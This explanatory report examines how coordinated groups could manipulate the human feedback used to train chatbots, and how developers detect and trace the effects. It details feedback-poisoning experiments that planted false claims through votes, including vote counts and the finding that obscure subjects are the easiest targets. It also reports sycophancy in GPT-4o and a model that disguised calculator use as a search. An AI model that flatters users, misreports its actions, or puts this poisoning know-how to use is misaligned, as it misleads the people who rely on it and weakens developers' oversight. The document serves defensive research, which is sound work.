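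The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. People's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, their choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature of the model's answers without changing the others. The developer also has to know which comparisons came from the same person, which rules out feedback it has fully unlinked from users. The definition considers only one person changing their answers while everyone else's stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover a group acting together.

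### Limiting a group to its share

Kim and colleagues accept that people may gain by lying, but limit how much a group can gain. Ordinary training teaches a model to maximize reward, so if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the model always gives the first. Their model would give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time.

With more than two answers, the comparisons give only an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. If 70% of people prefer answer B to answer A, at most 30% can have A as their favorite. The method calculates this limit, u, for every answer and has the model give each answer in proportion to its u.

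Suppose a group makes up a share w of the raters and has the same favorite answer. Kim and colleagues prove that, whatever its members report about the other answers, the model will give that favorite with a probability of at most

u / (u + 1 − w)

which is never more than (w + 1)/2. For a group with 5% of the raters, that general limit is 52.5%, which sounds alarming. But if nobody else prefers the group's favorite to its strongest rival, u is also 5% and so is the limit. If 30% of people prefer it to that rival, the limit is 24%. The group can get close to half only when its favorite is also widely popular as a second choice, and in that case it's hard to call the result captured.

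The test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. A group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favorite by 6.1 percentage points on average under ordinary preference training, and by 1.2 points under a method that looks for answers no other answer can beat. Under one version of the proportional method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

Proportionality makes the model's choices less popular on average. People preferred the fully proportional model's movie to a random one 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinarily trained model's movie. Developers can adjust a setting to balance proportionality against popularity. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model this way, but measured only popularity and proportionality, so resistance to manipulation in a chatbot remains untested.

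The proof assumes that everyone has a complete ranking of the answers and that the developer has enough comparisons to know what share of the whole population prefers each answer in every pair. It also takes the group's share as given, so fifty fake accounts among 1,000 raters count as 5% of the population, and the rule represents them accordingly. That may be tolerable for movies or writing style, but if the group's favorite answer is dangerous medical advice, a developer can't accept giving it to one user in twenty and would need a separate safety check.

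### Whether one survey can support bridging

Bridging could completely exclude a group's favorite if people on the other side reject it. Without past ratings, the developer has to work out people's viewpoints from the survey itself, as the 2023 constitution project did when it grouped voters by their votes.

The questions have to overlap for this to work. If a study has 1,000 prompts and gives each person 20 at random, two participants will share only 0.4 prompts on average. If everyone answers the same 20 contested questions first, the developer can compare any two people directly. Suppose there are two camps, and people give their own camp's usual answer 70% of the time. If the developer assigns each person to the camp that matches most of their answers, it would place 84% of people correctly after 5 questions and 97% after 20. A survey about as long as OpenAI's could therefore provide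 enough information if it were designed for this purpose.

Honest people are easy to place this way, but attackers can choose which camp to join, and bridging lets them sway the result with the fewest people by joining the smaller one. Suppose 800 honest participants belong to one camp and 150 to the other, and a proposal needs a majority in both. If 60% of the larger camp but only 60 of the 150 people in the smaller camp support it, it fails. If 50 attackers then answer the shared questions like members of the smaller camp and support the proposal, it has 110 votes out of 200 in that camp and passes. Attackers could block a popular proposal in the same way.

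Westwood's agents show that AI can keep up such a pose. When told to favor one US party, they still reported roughly the same mix of party loyalties as before, but at least 97% of them backed that party's presidential candidate. To a developer using bridging, this would look like strong agreement between Democrats and Republicans.

A developer could sort people into camps using answers that a survey panel recorded before anyone knew the subject. Attackers would have had to fake those answers in advance. The developer could also invite people at random to limit the number of attackers. Tipping the smaller camp in this example takes 31 fake members, and a random draw with a good response rate would rarely let in more than a few.

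## Whether anyone can see what the feedback did to the model

Some organized groups will still get past a careful choice of participants and a good voting rule. On a platform, people can see the result and contest it, but a developer has to find a substitute for that visibility.

### What happens once people can see a note

Notes on X that reach helpful status do so a median of 6.2 hours after they are written, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). To measure how much display increases ratings, Chuai and colleagues counted the ratings on 43,782 displayed notes in the four hours before and after each one first appeared. Ratings jumped by 39.3% overall when notes were displayed, by 89.5% for notes that later lost their helpful status and by 17.3% for notes that kept it.

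The team also compared each rater's voting history with the note writer's. Raters who usually disagreed with the writer cast 7.9% of the votes in those eight hours, while raters who usually agreed cast 26.5%. After a note was displayed, opponents became more negative about it and everyone else became more positive. These shifts were at least three times as large for notes that later disappeared.

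The new votes could be correcting mistakes or lowering the scores of good notes. Chuai and colleagues think they mostly do the latter. The overall balance of votes improved after display, even for notes that later disappeared. Opponents were especially negative about notes that cited high-quality sources. When the team reran X's algorithm without the opponents' votes, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of other notes.

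This evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Removing a note's harshest critics would raise almost any score. A note can also pass the threshold through a lucky run of early votes, and later votes would then lower its score even if every rater was honest. The team assessed the quality of the notes' sources, which doesn't show whether the lost notes were accurate. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish between personal bias, partisan disagreement and coordination with their data.

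Visibility helps hostile factions as well as honest raters. Notes on political posts had 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts, while notes on science posts had 31% lower odds.

### Planting a false claim with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings can change what a model states as fact. They simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, could write prompts and vote on the replies but could not edit the replies or the training data. The attacker upvoted replies that contained a false claim and downvoted those that didn't.

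The team mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. Of the 2,000 examples in the mix, 10% were poisoned, meaning someone supplied them to change a model's behavior in a chosen direction. The team then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, on the whole set.

They tried this with a made-up animal, a false financial headline and an insecure way of writing code. They tested the trained model by asking it to choose between a true and a false option and by asking it open questions.

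| What the votes favored | Chose it over the correct option | Produced it in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | Almost never |
| False financial headline | 81% (34% before) | Almost never |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many school and university subjects, barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

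The last column shows that the attack had limited effect on open questions, which are mostly what chatbot users ask. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model answered open questions about the animal or the headline from its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The team's conference poster reports 11% for the animal and 8% for the headline at large data volumes.

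The obstacle was the attacker's limited access. When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers into the training data directly, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. They suggest that votes can strengthen a habit the model already has more easily than overturn its knowledge. Zephyr's earlier training data presumably included plenty of insecure code before anyone voted for such code. If they are right, a group could push a model toward one side of an existing dispute more easily than it could make the model repeat an invented fact.

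The version of *LLM Hypnosis* from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also covers a second training method, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes. Its results look much weaker than the first method's, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The poisoned option gained about 11% in the two-option test, and the false content appeared in 5% of open answers.

### Whether one person could supply enough votes

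One person could cast the 200 votes in these experiments in a few evenings. But they might not matter at a large developer, where they would be a tiny part of the data.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user received ten replies a week and rated one in a thousand, about as often as Meta's users gave hearts, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week. The 200 votes that made up 10% of everything the model learned from in the experiment would be 0.004% of that weekly total.

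Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Their reasoning is that the poisoned examples all push the model the same way, while honest feedback on other subjects hardly pushes back. They tested this with the financial headline. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 85% of the time among 2,000 clean examples and 73% among 10,000. (The paper's text gives the second mix as one poisoned example to 100 clean ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples, so the dose is uncertain.)

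The larger amount of clean data removed about a quarter of the effect, measured from the 34% baseline. That is a small reduction for so much dilution, but the result doesn't show what would happen among a million clean examples.

Large developers also don't have to train on every rating they collect. If OpenAI gathered 50 million ratings over ten weeks and trained on a random million of them, only about four of an attacker's 200 votes would be likely to be included. Getting 200 included would take about 10,000 votes. Most individuals couldn't cast that many, but a crowd could. About 6% of the subscribers to the Telegram channel used to attack notes on X would be enough if each cast one vote. They would first have to get the chatbot to produce the claim, though, which is more work than rating a note.

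The clean data in the experiment came from a general dataset, so it probably contained little that contradicted the planted claims. On a real service, many users ask about stock prices and would vote for accurate answers, but almost nobody asks about an obscure company or a minor historical figure. Such subjects are the easiest to plant claims about, and the fewest people might notice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

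The best-documented case of user feedback making a released model worse did not involve an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes to its use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

Together, the changes made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the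 other changes.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations. In an A/B test, a live comparison on a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and release it.

The warning may have been more specific than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the findings of a New York Times investigation into the episode. The new version won the A/B test because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told management the model was too sycophantic, and management released it anyway.

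OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it on Friday. Users soon complained in public that the chatbot was sucking up to them, and OpenAI's chief executive promised a fix (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, they began replacing the model with an earlier version, a rollback that took about 24 hours.

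The update was therefore gone about five days after its release began. On X, posts that get a helpful note get their first one after an average of 65.7 hours. So when a flaw is this obvious, a developer can respond almost as quickly as a platform.

The A/B test failed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then checked whether users approved. If a group had dominated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also made up part of the test audience, its members would have approved of the result too. Meta's trial of heart reactions avoided some of this problem because the team scored helpfulness separately and could see it fall.

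The public may also have reacted more to the change than to the flattery. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy but had not caused the same outcry. A group that shifted a model a little with each update might attract less attention than one that shifted it all at once.

### Why a narrow claim could go unnoticed

Flattery appeared in conversations on every subject, so huge numbers of people saw it. A planted claim appears only when someone asks about its subject. Suppose a chatbot sends a billion replies a week, and one in every 100,000 people who read a bad reply complains. If a tenth of all replies are flattering, the developer receives 1,000 complaints a week. If a planted claim concerns a subject that comes up once in a million replies, and the model repeats the claim half the time, 500 people a week will read it, and the developer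 can expect about one complaint every four years.

Even that is probably optimistic, because people usually ask about things they don't know. Users can recognize flattery, but someone who asks a chatbot which of two obscure companies has the better safety record can't easily tell when the answer is wrong. ChatGPT's users could also remember how it had talked to them the week before, while someone who asks a question once has no earlier answer for comparison. A developer that received a complaint would probably treat the error as an ordinary chatbot mistake.

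A later case at OpenAI shows how long a fairly narrow change can go unexplained even when the developer knows about it. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

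The finding didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI identified the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 the following year. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response was almost 80 times as likely to mention goblins as any other response. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit had then spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen the personality.

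The signal was OpenAI's own, so this was not captured feedback. The goblins were also harmless, and the company might have moved faster if they had been dangerous. But they should have been easier to find than a planted claim, because anyone can search for the word "goblin" and a model can phrase a false claim in many ways. GPT-5.5 also inherited the habit, because OpenAI started training it before finding the cause.

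### Testing the subjects that people rated

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly. These steps would probably catch another broad change in personality, but they would catch a planted claim only if the developer asked the model about the right subject.

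Once the developer knows the subject, a short test can detect the change. Suppose the old model gives a false answer 5% of the time and the new one gives it 50% of the time. If the developer asks each model 20 times and raises an alarm at five or more false answers, the test will catch the new model more than 99% of the time. The old model would set off the alarm about once in 400 tests.

Whether a developer can see the effect also depends on the form of the question. In the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the invented animal showed up clearly when the model had to choose between two statements, but hardly at all in open answers. A two-option test could therefore show a developer that poisoned feedback had started to work before users saw much effect. But it could also flag changes that would never reach users.

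A developer could find the subjects to test in the feedback itself. The attacker in those experiments had to vote on replies that contained the false claim, so the claim was in the data. Before release, the developer could extract the question behind each conversation used for training and put it to both the old and the new model. Another model could then pick out the pairs of answers in which a factual statement or a recommendation had changed.

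This comparison would take two million answers for a million rated conversations, which a large developer could afford. But a new model is supposed to give different answers. Even if the comparison flagged only 1% of the questions, staff would have 10,000 changes to examine, most of them legitimate corrections. They could start with subjects where many of the ratings came from new accounts or arrived in a short period, much as X's algorithm takes account of sudden bursts of ratings. This would work less well against a group that spread a slant over many subjects and kept each change small.

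### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI now uses a more general method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how it previews a model's behavior by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier one:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and remove identifying details.
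2. They delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another.
3. Automated graders look for known kinds of misbehavior in the new replies, and a separate audit looks for unfamiliar ones.
4. The share of bad replies becomes a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release.
5. After release, staff measure real conversations in the same way and check the forecast.

The last two steps provide a public, or at least recorded, prediction that later events can prove wrong, which platforms have and most training lacks. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15.

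In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by at least half between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds of misbehavior tracked for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change. The largest error was a factor of 21, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

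GPT-5.1 had learned to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Nobody had thought to test for this problem, but the audit of the simulation's replayed conversations would also have caught it before release. The same method could reveal an unexpected effect of feedback if it was common enough.

A planted claim probably wouldn't be. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behavior occurs with frequency f, the chance that it appears at least once among n replayed conversations is

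1 − (1 − f)^n

The planted claim in the earlier example appeared in one reply in two million, so a million replays would have a 39% chance of including it. For a claim that appears once in ten million replies, the chance is about 10%. Even if the replays included the claim, a grader would have to recognize a plausible falsehood in a single reply. The graders that Williams and colleagues used look for forbidden content and for misconduct such as deceiving the user about tools.

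Replays also depend on what people have already asked. They would miss a claim that a group plants about a future election or an unreleased product, because earlier conversations would contain few questions about it. Questions drawn from the rated conversations would be a better sample than ordinary traffic, since they concentrate on the subjects that the ratings could have changed.

OpenAI's most recent releases combine several of these checks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model OpenAI released in September, describes tests built from difficult conversations with real users and says that OpenAI keeps monitoring the same categories after launch. The company also simulated the model's work on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehavior about half as often as they had for the previous model. OpenAI also reruns the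 methods that tricked earlier models into giving dangerous help.

Developers could do the same with feedback by recording every planted claim they discover and testing all later models for it. That would stop a group from using the same claim twice. The other tests cover harmful content, security and agents that exceed their authority, so a model that had learned a falsehood about an obscure company would probably pass them.

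### Releasing in stages and publishing the ratings

A developer can also limit the damage from problems its tests miss by releasing a new model to a small share of users first. In the example of a billion weekly replies, a release to 1% of users would produce a million flattering replies and ten complaints a week. That could be enough to stop the release, particularly if the developer asked those users what had changed instead of just counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI went from its A/B test to all users within two days, so complaints had little time to build up at a smaller scale.

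Releasing the model to 1% of users would cut the planted claim's weekly readers from 500 to five, but it would also make discovery a hundred times less likely during that stage. Staged release is therefore a good defense against broad changes, but it only delays the harm from narrow ones unless someone is testing for them at the same time.

Outsiders could help look for narrow changes if they had the data. Researchers have found manipulation on Community Notes because X publishes every rating. AI developers can't easily publish their ratings, since a rating of a chatbot's reply means little without the conversation, and conversations are private. As OpenAI points out, outside evaluators generally can't see how people use its models.

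Public conversations can partly substitute for a company's own data. OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Independent researchers could therefore run a rough version of the test on any model they can use. But they couldn't learn from WildChat which subjects a group has been voting on.

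A developer could publish that information without the conversations by releasing weekly counts of ratings on each subject and the share that came from new accounts. A journalist or a company that noticed hundreds of votes on an obscure subject could then ask the model about it. But attackers could use the counts to check whether their votes had been recorded, and small counts might reveal something about individual users. The developer could reduce both problems by publishing only after it has finished collecting ratings for a model and by leaving out subjects that few accounts had rated. However, a small group of attackers targeting an obscure subject could then fall below the cutoff.

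## Tracing a model's behavior to the feedback that caused it

A developer that catches its model repeating a false claim still has to find out where the model learned it. Data attribution is the task of estimating which training examples caused a model's behavior. A developer that finds the responsible ratings can leave them out of the next training run and check what else the same contributors rated.

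### Starting with the reward signals

Tracing a behavior to its cause can start with simple comparisons. OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors to the Nerdy reward signal by comparing, for each task, the rewards for answers written during training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for answers that didn't. It then tracked how often these mentions appeared during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggested that the Nerdy training had caused the wider habit.

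A habit like this can outlast the reward that caused it, because developers reuse models' answers as training examples for later models. When OpenAI searched the answers reused to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and then also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Finding the reward signal was enough in this case because OpenAI had designed it. If the signal had come from a reward model trained on users' ratings, OpenAI would also have needed to know which of perhaps millions of ratings had caused that model to reward mentions of goblins.

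### How an influence function works

The direct way to measure the effect of one rating is to retrain the model without it, but doing that for every rating would take too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect without retraining. Their method, which comes from statistics, estimates only how much the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more.

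Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a model and L(z) for the loss on example z. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over n examples. At that point the average loss is flat, so a small change to any number in θ makes almost no difference. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε:

1. The extra weight tilts the average loss by ε · ∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list showing how steeply the loss on z changes with each number in θ.
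2. The lowest point moves until the average loss is flat again. It moves a short way if the loss curves sharply and a long way if it curves gently. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures, so the change in θ is about −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).
3. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the test loss shows how much the test loss changes.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

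A positive influence means that more weight on z would make the test result worse. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the formula also predicts the effect of deleting it.

In the earlier vote, 100 honest people split 73 to 27 in favor of answer A, and one person then cast 20 votes for B from separate accounts. The model fitted to these votes has one parameter, the gap between the two answers' scores. If the test is a trusted judgment that A is better, a vote for B has an influence of 1.0 and a vote for A has an influence of −0.64. The formula predicts that deleting one vote for B would lower the test loss by 1/120, or 0.0083, very close to the 0.0084 found by refitting the scores. For all 20 false votes, it predicts 0.167, a little below the 0.182 found by refitting.

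However, all 47 votes for B have the same influence, including the 27 honest ones. A developer can use the formula to find which ratings pushed the model in a given direction, but not to tell a manipulator from someone who sincerely prefers B. For that, the developer needs to know more about who cast the votes.

### Why the Hessian is expensive

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of numbers in the model, so for a model with eight billion numbers it would have 64 billion billion entries. The work of inverting it grows with the cube of the model's size.

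Koh and Liang avoid writing out the table. A computer can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient. It can approximate H⁻¹ · ∇L(test) by repeating that step, using one randomly chosen training example each time. The result is the same for every training example, so each one then needs only its own gradient and a single multiplication. On a simple model that recognized handwritten digits, the predictions closely matched the results when Koh and Liang deleted images and retrained.

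The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. Neither assumption holds for a large language model, and even the faster calculation becomes slow at that size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters by replacing the Hessian with an approximation that is much faster to invert.

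*DataInf* (2023) offers a rougher shortcut for models fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. The Hessian is roughly an average over training examples, and the method replaces the inverse of that average with the average of the inverses. The two are not equal (for the numbers 1 and 3, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.67), but each single-example inverse has a simple formula, so the computer only has to multiply gradients.

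### Finding biased labels in preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues used this shortcut in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) to look for biased ratings in a reward model's training data. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. To imitate raters who favor long answers, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer reply won. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% in favor of the more sycophantic reply. They then trained a reward model on each altered dataset and ranked the comparisons by influence.

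Given one flipped and one unflipped label chosen at random, the influence score ranks the flipped one as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%. Influence scores also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

Those results beat the alternatives but would still leave a developer with many false alarms. If the influence scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow bell curves of equal width, catching half of the roughly 626 labels flipped toward sycophancy would also mean flagging about 3,100 unflipped ones.

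Min and colleagues then searched the original data, with no flipped labels, for signs that raters had favored length. People who checked the 100 most suspicious comparisons judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabeled. The comparisons the method flagged were more than three times as likely to be judged mislabeled as random ones, but deleting them all would have removed nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones. There is no evidence that the raters had coordinated.

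This tracing depends on a clean test set aimed at the suspected bias. Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the better reply was also short to find the length bias, and 171 in which the better reply was helpful and objective to find the sycophancy. General-purpose test data worked less well, and the 80% figure fell to 62% when they took the test set from a different dataset. A targeted set of about 50 comparisons was enough.

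Once a developer knew which factual claim had been planted, it could write 50 such comparisons in an afternoon, but it couldn't write them for a claim that nobody had noticed. Min and colleagues compress each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which takes 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons. After that, calculating the influence scores takes about a minute and a half, so a developer could test one suspicion after another.

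When values are contested, whoever writes the test set decides what counts as biased. In another experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert and an ordinary rater who agreed about how correct, coherent, complex and wordy each answer was but weighted these qualities differently. The method found the comparisons that pulled the reward model away from the expert's choices, and the researchers used them to bring the rater's judgments closer to the expert's. This is useful when the expert is right, but in a survey of public values, the same procedure would identify people who disagree with the developer.

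### Tracing an unplanned behavior in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One of its last training stages trained it directly on 378,341 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After that stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction. It had almost never done so before, and it still refused the same requests without the instruction.

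Their method compares patterns of activity inside the model instead of gradients:

1. They take a prompt that the model answers differently after training and feed both answers through the earlier version of the model. The difference in its internal activity gives a direction for the change in behavior.
2. They do the same with the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair, which gives the direction in which that pair pushes the model.
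3. They rank the training pairs by how closely the two directions match.

For the harmful compliance, they averaged the direction over 150 prompts. Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model read every pair. The direction and gradient methods are closely related. *Concept Influence* shows that simple probes of a model's internal activity approximate a form of influence function and run more than 20 times as fast as gradient-based methods.

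The probe also helped Xiao and Aranguri discover the fault. They compared random prompts from real users with random training pairs and grouped those that pointed in the same direction. One group showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, another showed that it had become wordier when greeted, and a third revealed the harmful compliance. This method reduces the need to know what to look for, but a person still has to read the groups and recognize a problem. As with OpenAI's replayed conversations, a random sample of prompts would probably miss a narrow planted claim.

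To check whether the top-ranked pairs had caused the behavior, the team changed the data and retrained the model each time.

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers to the test prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Switch the labels of 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Switch the labels of the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% |
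| Remove every pair involving four suspect source models | 1.2% |

Filtering the traced pairs cut the behavior by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. In many of these pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Switching random labels also cut the behavior by 35%, so part of the benefit of switching probably didn't come from tracing. Wrong labels may weaken everything the model learns at this stage. Its score on a math test fell from 72.5% to about 68% after either kind of switching, whereas filtering caused no such drop.

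When the team removed only 3,000 pairs, having a language model look for toxic accepted answers worked better than the probe, lowering the rate to 3.5% instead of 5.1%. A developer may not need attribution for a fault that a reader can recognize in the data.

### Whether to act on sources

The largest reduction, 85%, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the answers in OLMo 2's dataset, and GPT-4o had graded them. Xiao and Aranguri measured how often each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 most suspicious pairs, then removed every pair that involved any of the four models with the highest rates. This is similar to a platform suspending an account after finding several bad posts.

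The evidence that these four sources caused the behavior is weak. Only 1.1% to 1.4% of each one's accepted answers were among the top 3,000, compared with 0.8% for the dataset as a whole. Together, the four had written 92,622 accepted answers, so removing them took out at least a quarter of the data, over three times as much as the largest filter removed. The team did not try removing four random sources for comparison. When they used the language model's toxicity ratings to choose the sources instead, they got four entirely different models, and removing those also cut the behavior by 60%. Either many sources contributed to the behavior, or removing almost any large group of them would have reduced it.

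The sources also differ from the accounts that a platform suspends. These sources wrote answers instead of rating them, had no wish to manipulate anyone, and each supplied thousands of examples. A developer that removes a source loses its good examples too. The effects of the removal can be hard to predict, because a single training example often affects several things at once. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) found this for examples that teach a model when to refuse.

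A better argument for looking at sources is that some causes can't be seen in single examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the newer OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Training on preference pairs raised the rate from 12% to 32%, yet the pairs contained no obvious examples of giving in. Using Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove 60,000 of the about 260,000 pairs made little difference.

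The models that wrote the answers explained much more. In about half the data, one large model had written all the accepted answers and one small model all the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in. A model trained on that half alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of source models, the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in.

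The same reasoning applies to human raters who each add a slight slant. Adding up the influence of all of an account's ratings strengthens a weak signal. In the bell-curve version of the sycophancy test, a biased label scores about 0.8 standard deviations above an honest one, which is too little to judge a single rating. But suppose an account has 20 ratings, all biased, and the developer investigates any account whose average is more than three standard errors above normal. The developer would catch about 70% of such accounts and wrongly investigate one honest account in 740. If the account had instead hidden five biased ratings among 45 honest ones, the developer would catch it less than 1% of the time.

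Pooling by account doesn't help with people who rate only once, but the developer can pool their ratings by recruitment channel, vendor or batch. A bad result for a whole channel would be a reason to retrain without it and compare the outcome with that of removing a random channel of the same size.

### Why tracing is harder when the model generates its own data

The methods above assume a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, is adjusted slightly based on their scores, and then writes new answers for the next round. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that an early example therefore changes both the model and the examples it learns from later, so they trace effects within one round at a time.

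A training example can look harmful in its own round but help in the long run, as Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL-IF* when they trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft. Their method follows an example's effect through later rounds. In two simulated robot tasks, they compared the method's predictions with what happened when they removed groups of examples and retrained. The correlation was about 0.2, which is low but better than the 0.06 and 0.14 of a simpler method. An example's effect on later data mattered very little, though they tested this over only two rounds.

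*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether such methods work on a language model. Its test system, BehaviorTrace, plants a behavior whose cause is known. Nautiyal gave a small model a few examples of answering one made-up word with another, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, some of the answers containing the second word received a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, deleting the boosted answers and retraining had weakened the behavior, while deleting the same number of random answers had no effect. The boosted answers should therefore be a real cause for a good tracing method to find.

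The tracing methods picked out training steps with boosted answers at over four times the rate of chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, worked about as well and beat every tracing method in two of three runs. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them get the same reward. Bonuses made the rewards differ, which led to large updates. The methods had therefore found the steps in which the model was learning, rather than the answers that taught it the behavior.

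Nautiyal then tried to pick out individual answers. By this point, over 80% of the model's answers contained the planted word, so answers without it were unusual. Scoring answers by how likely the model was to write them worked at least as well as the tracing methods. After Nautiyal corrected for this, two rankings put an answer with the behavior above one without it as often as the table shows. Chance is 0.5.

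| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient points toward the behavior | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The three runs had identical settings, but each would have led to a different conclusion. When Nautiyal drew a fresh set of answers from the model in run 2, the result fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A developer that traced a behavior once and acted on the result could easily remove the wrong data. Nautiyal recommends repeating the analysis over several runs and sets of answers, and checking that the analysis beats both gradient size and the likelihood of the answer.

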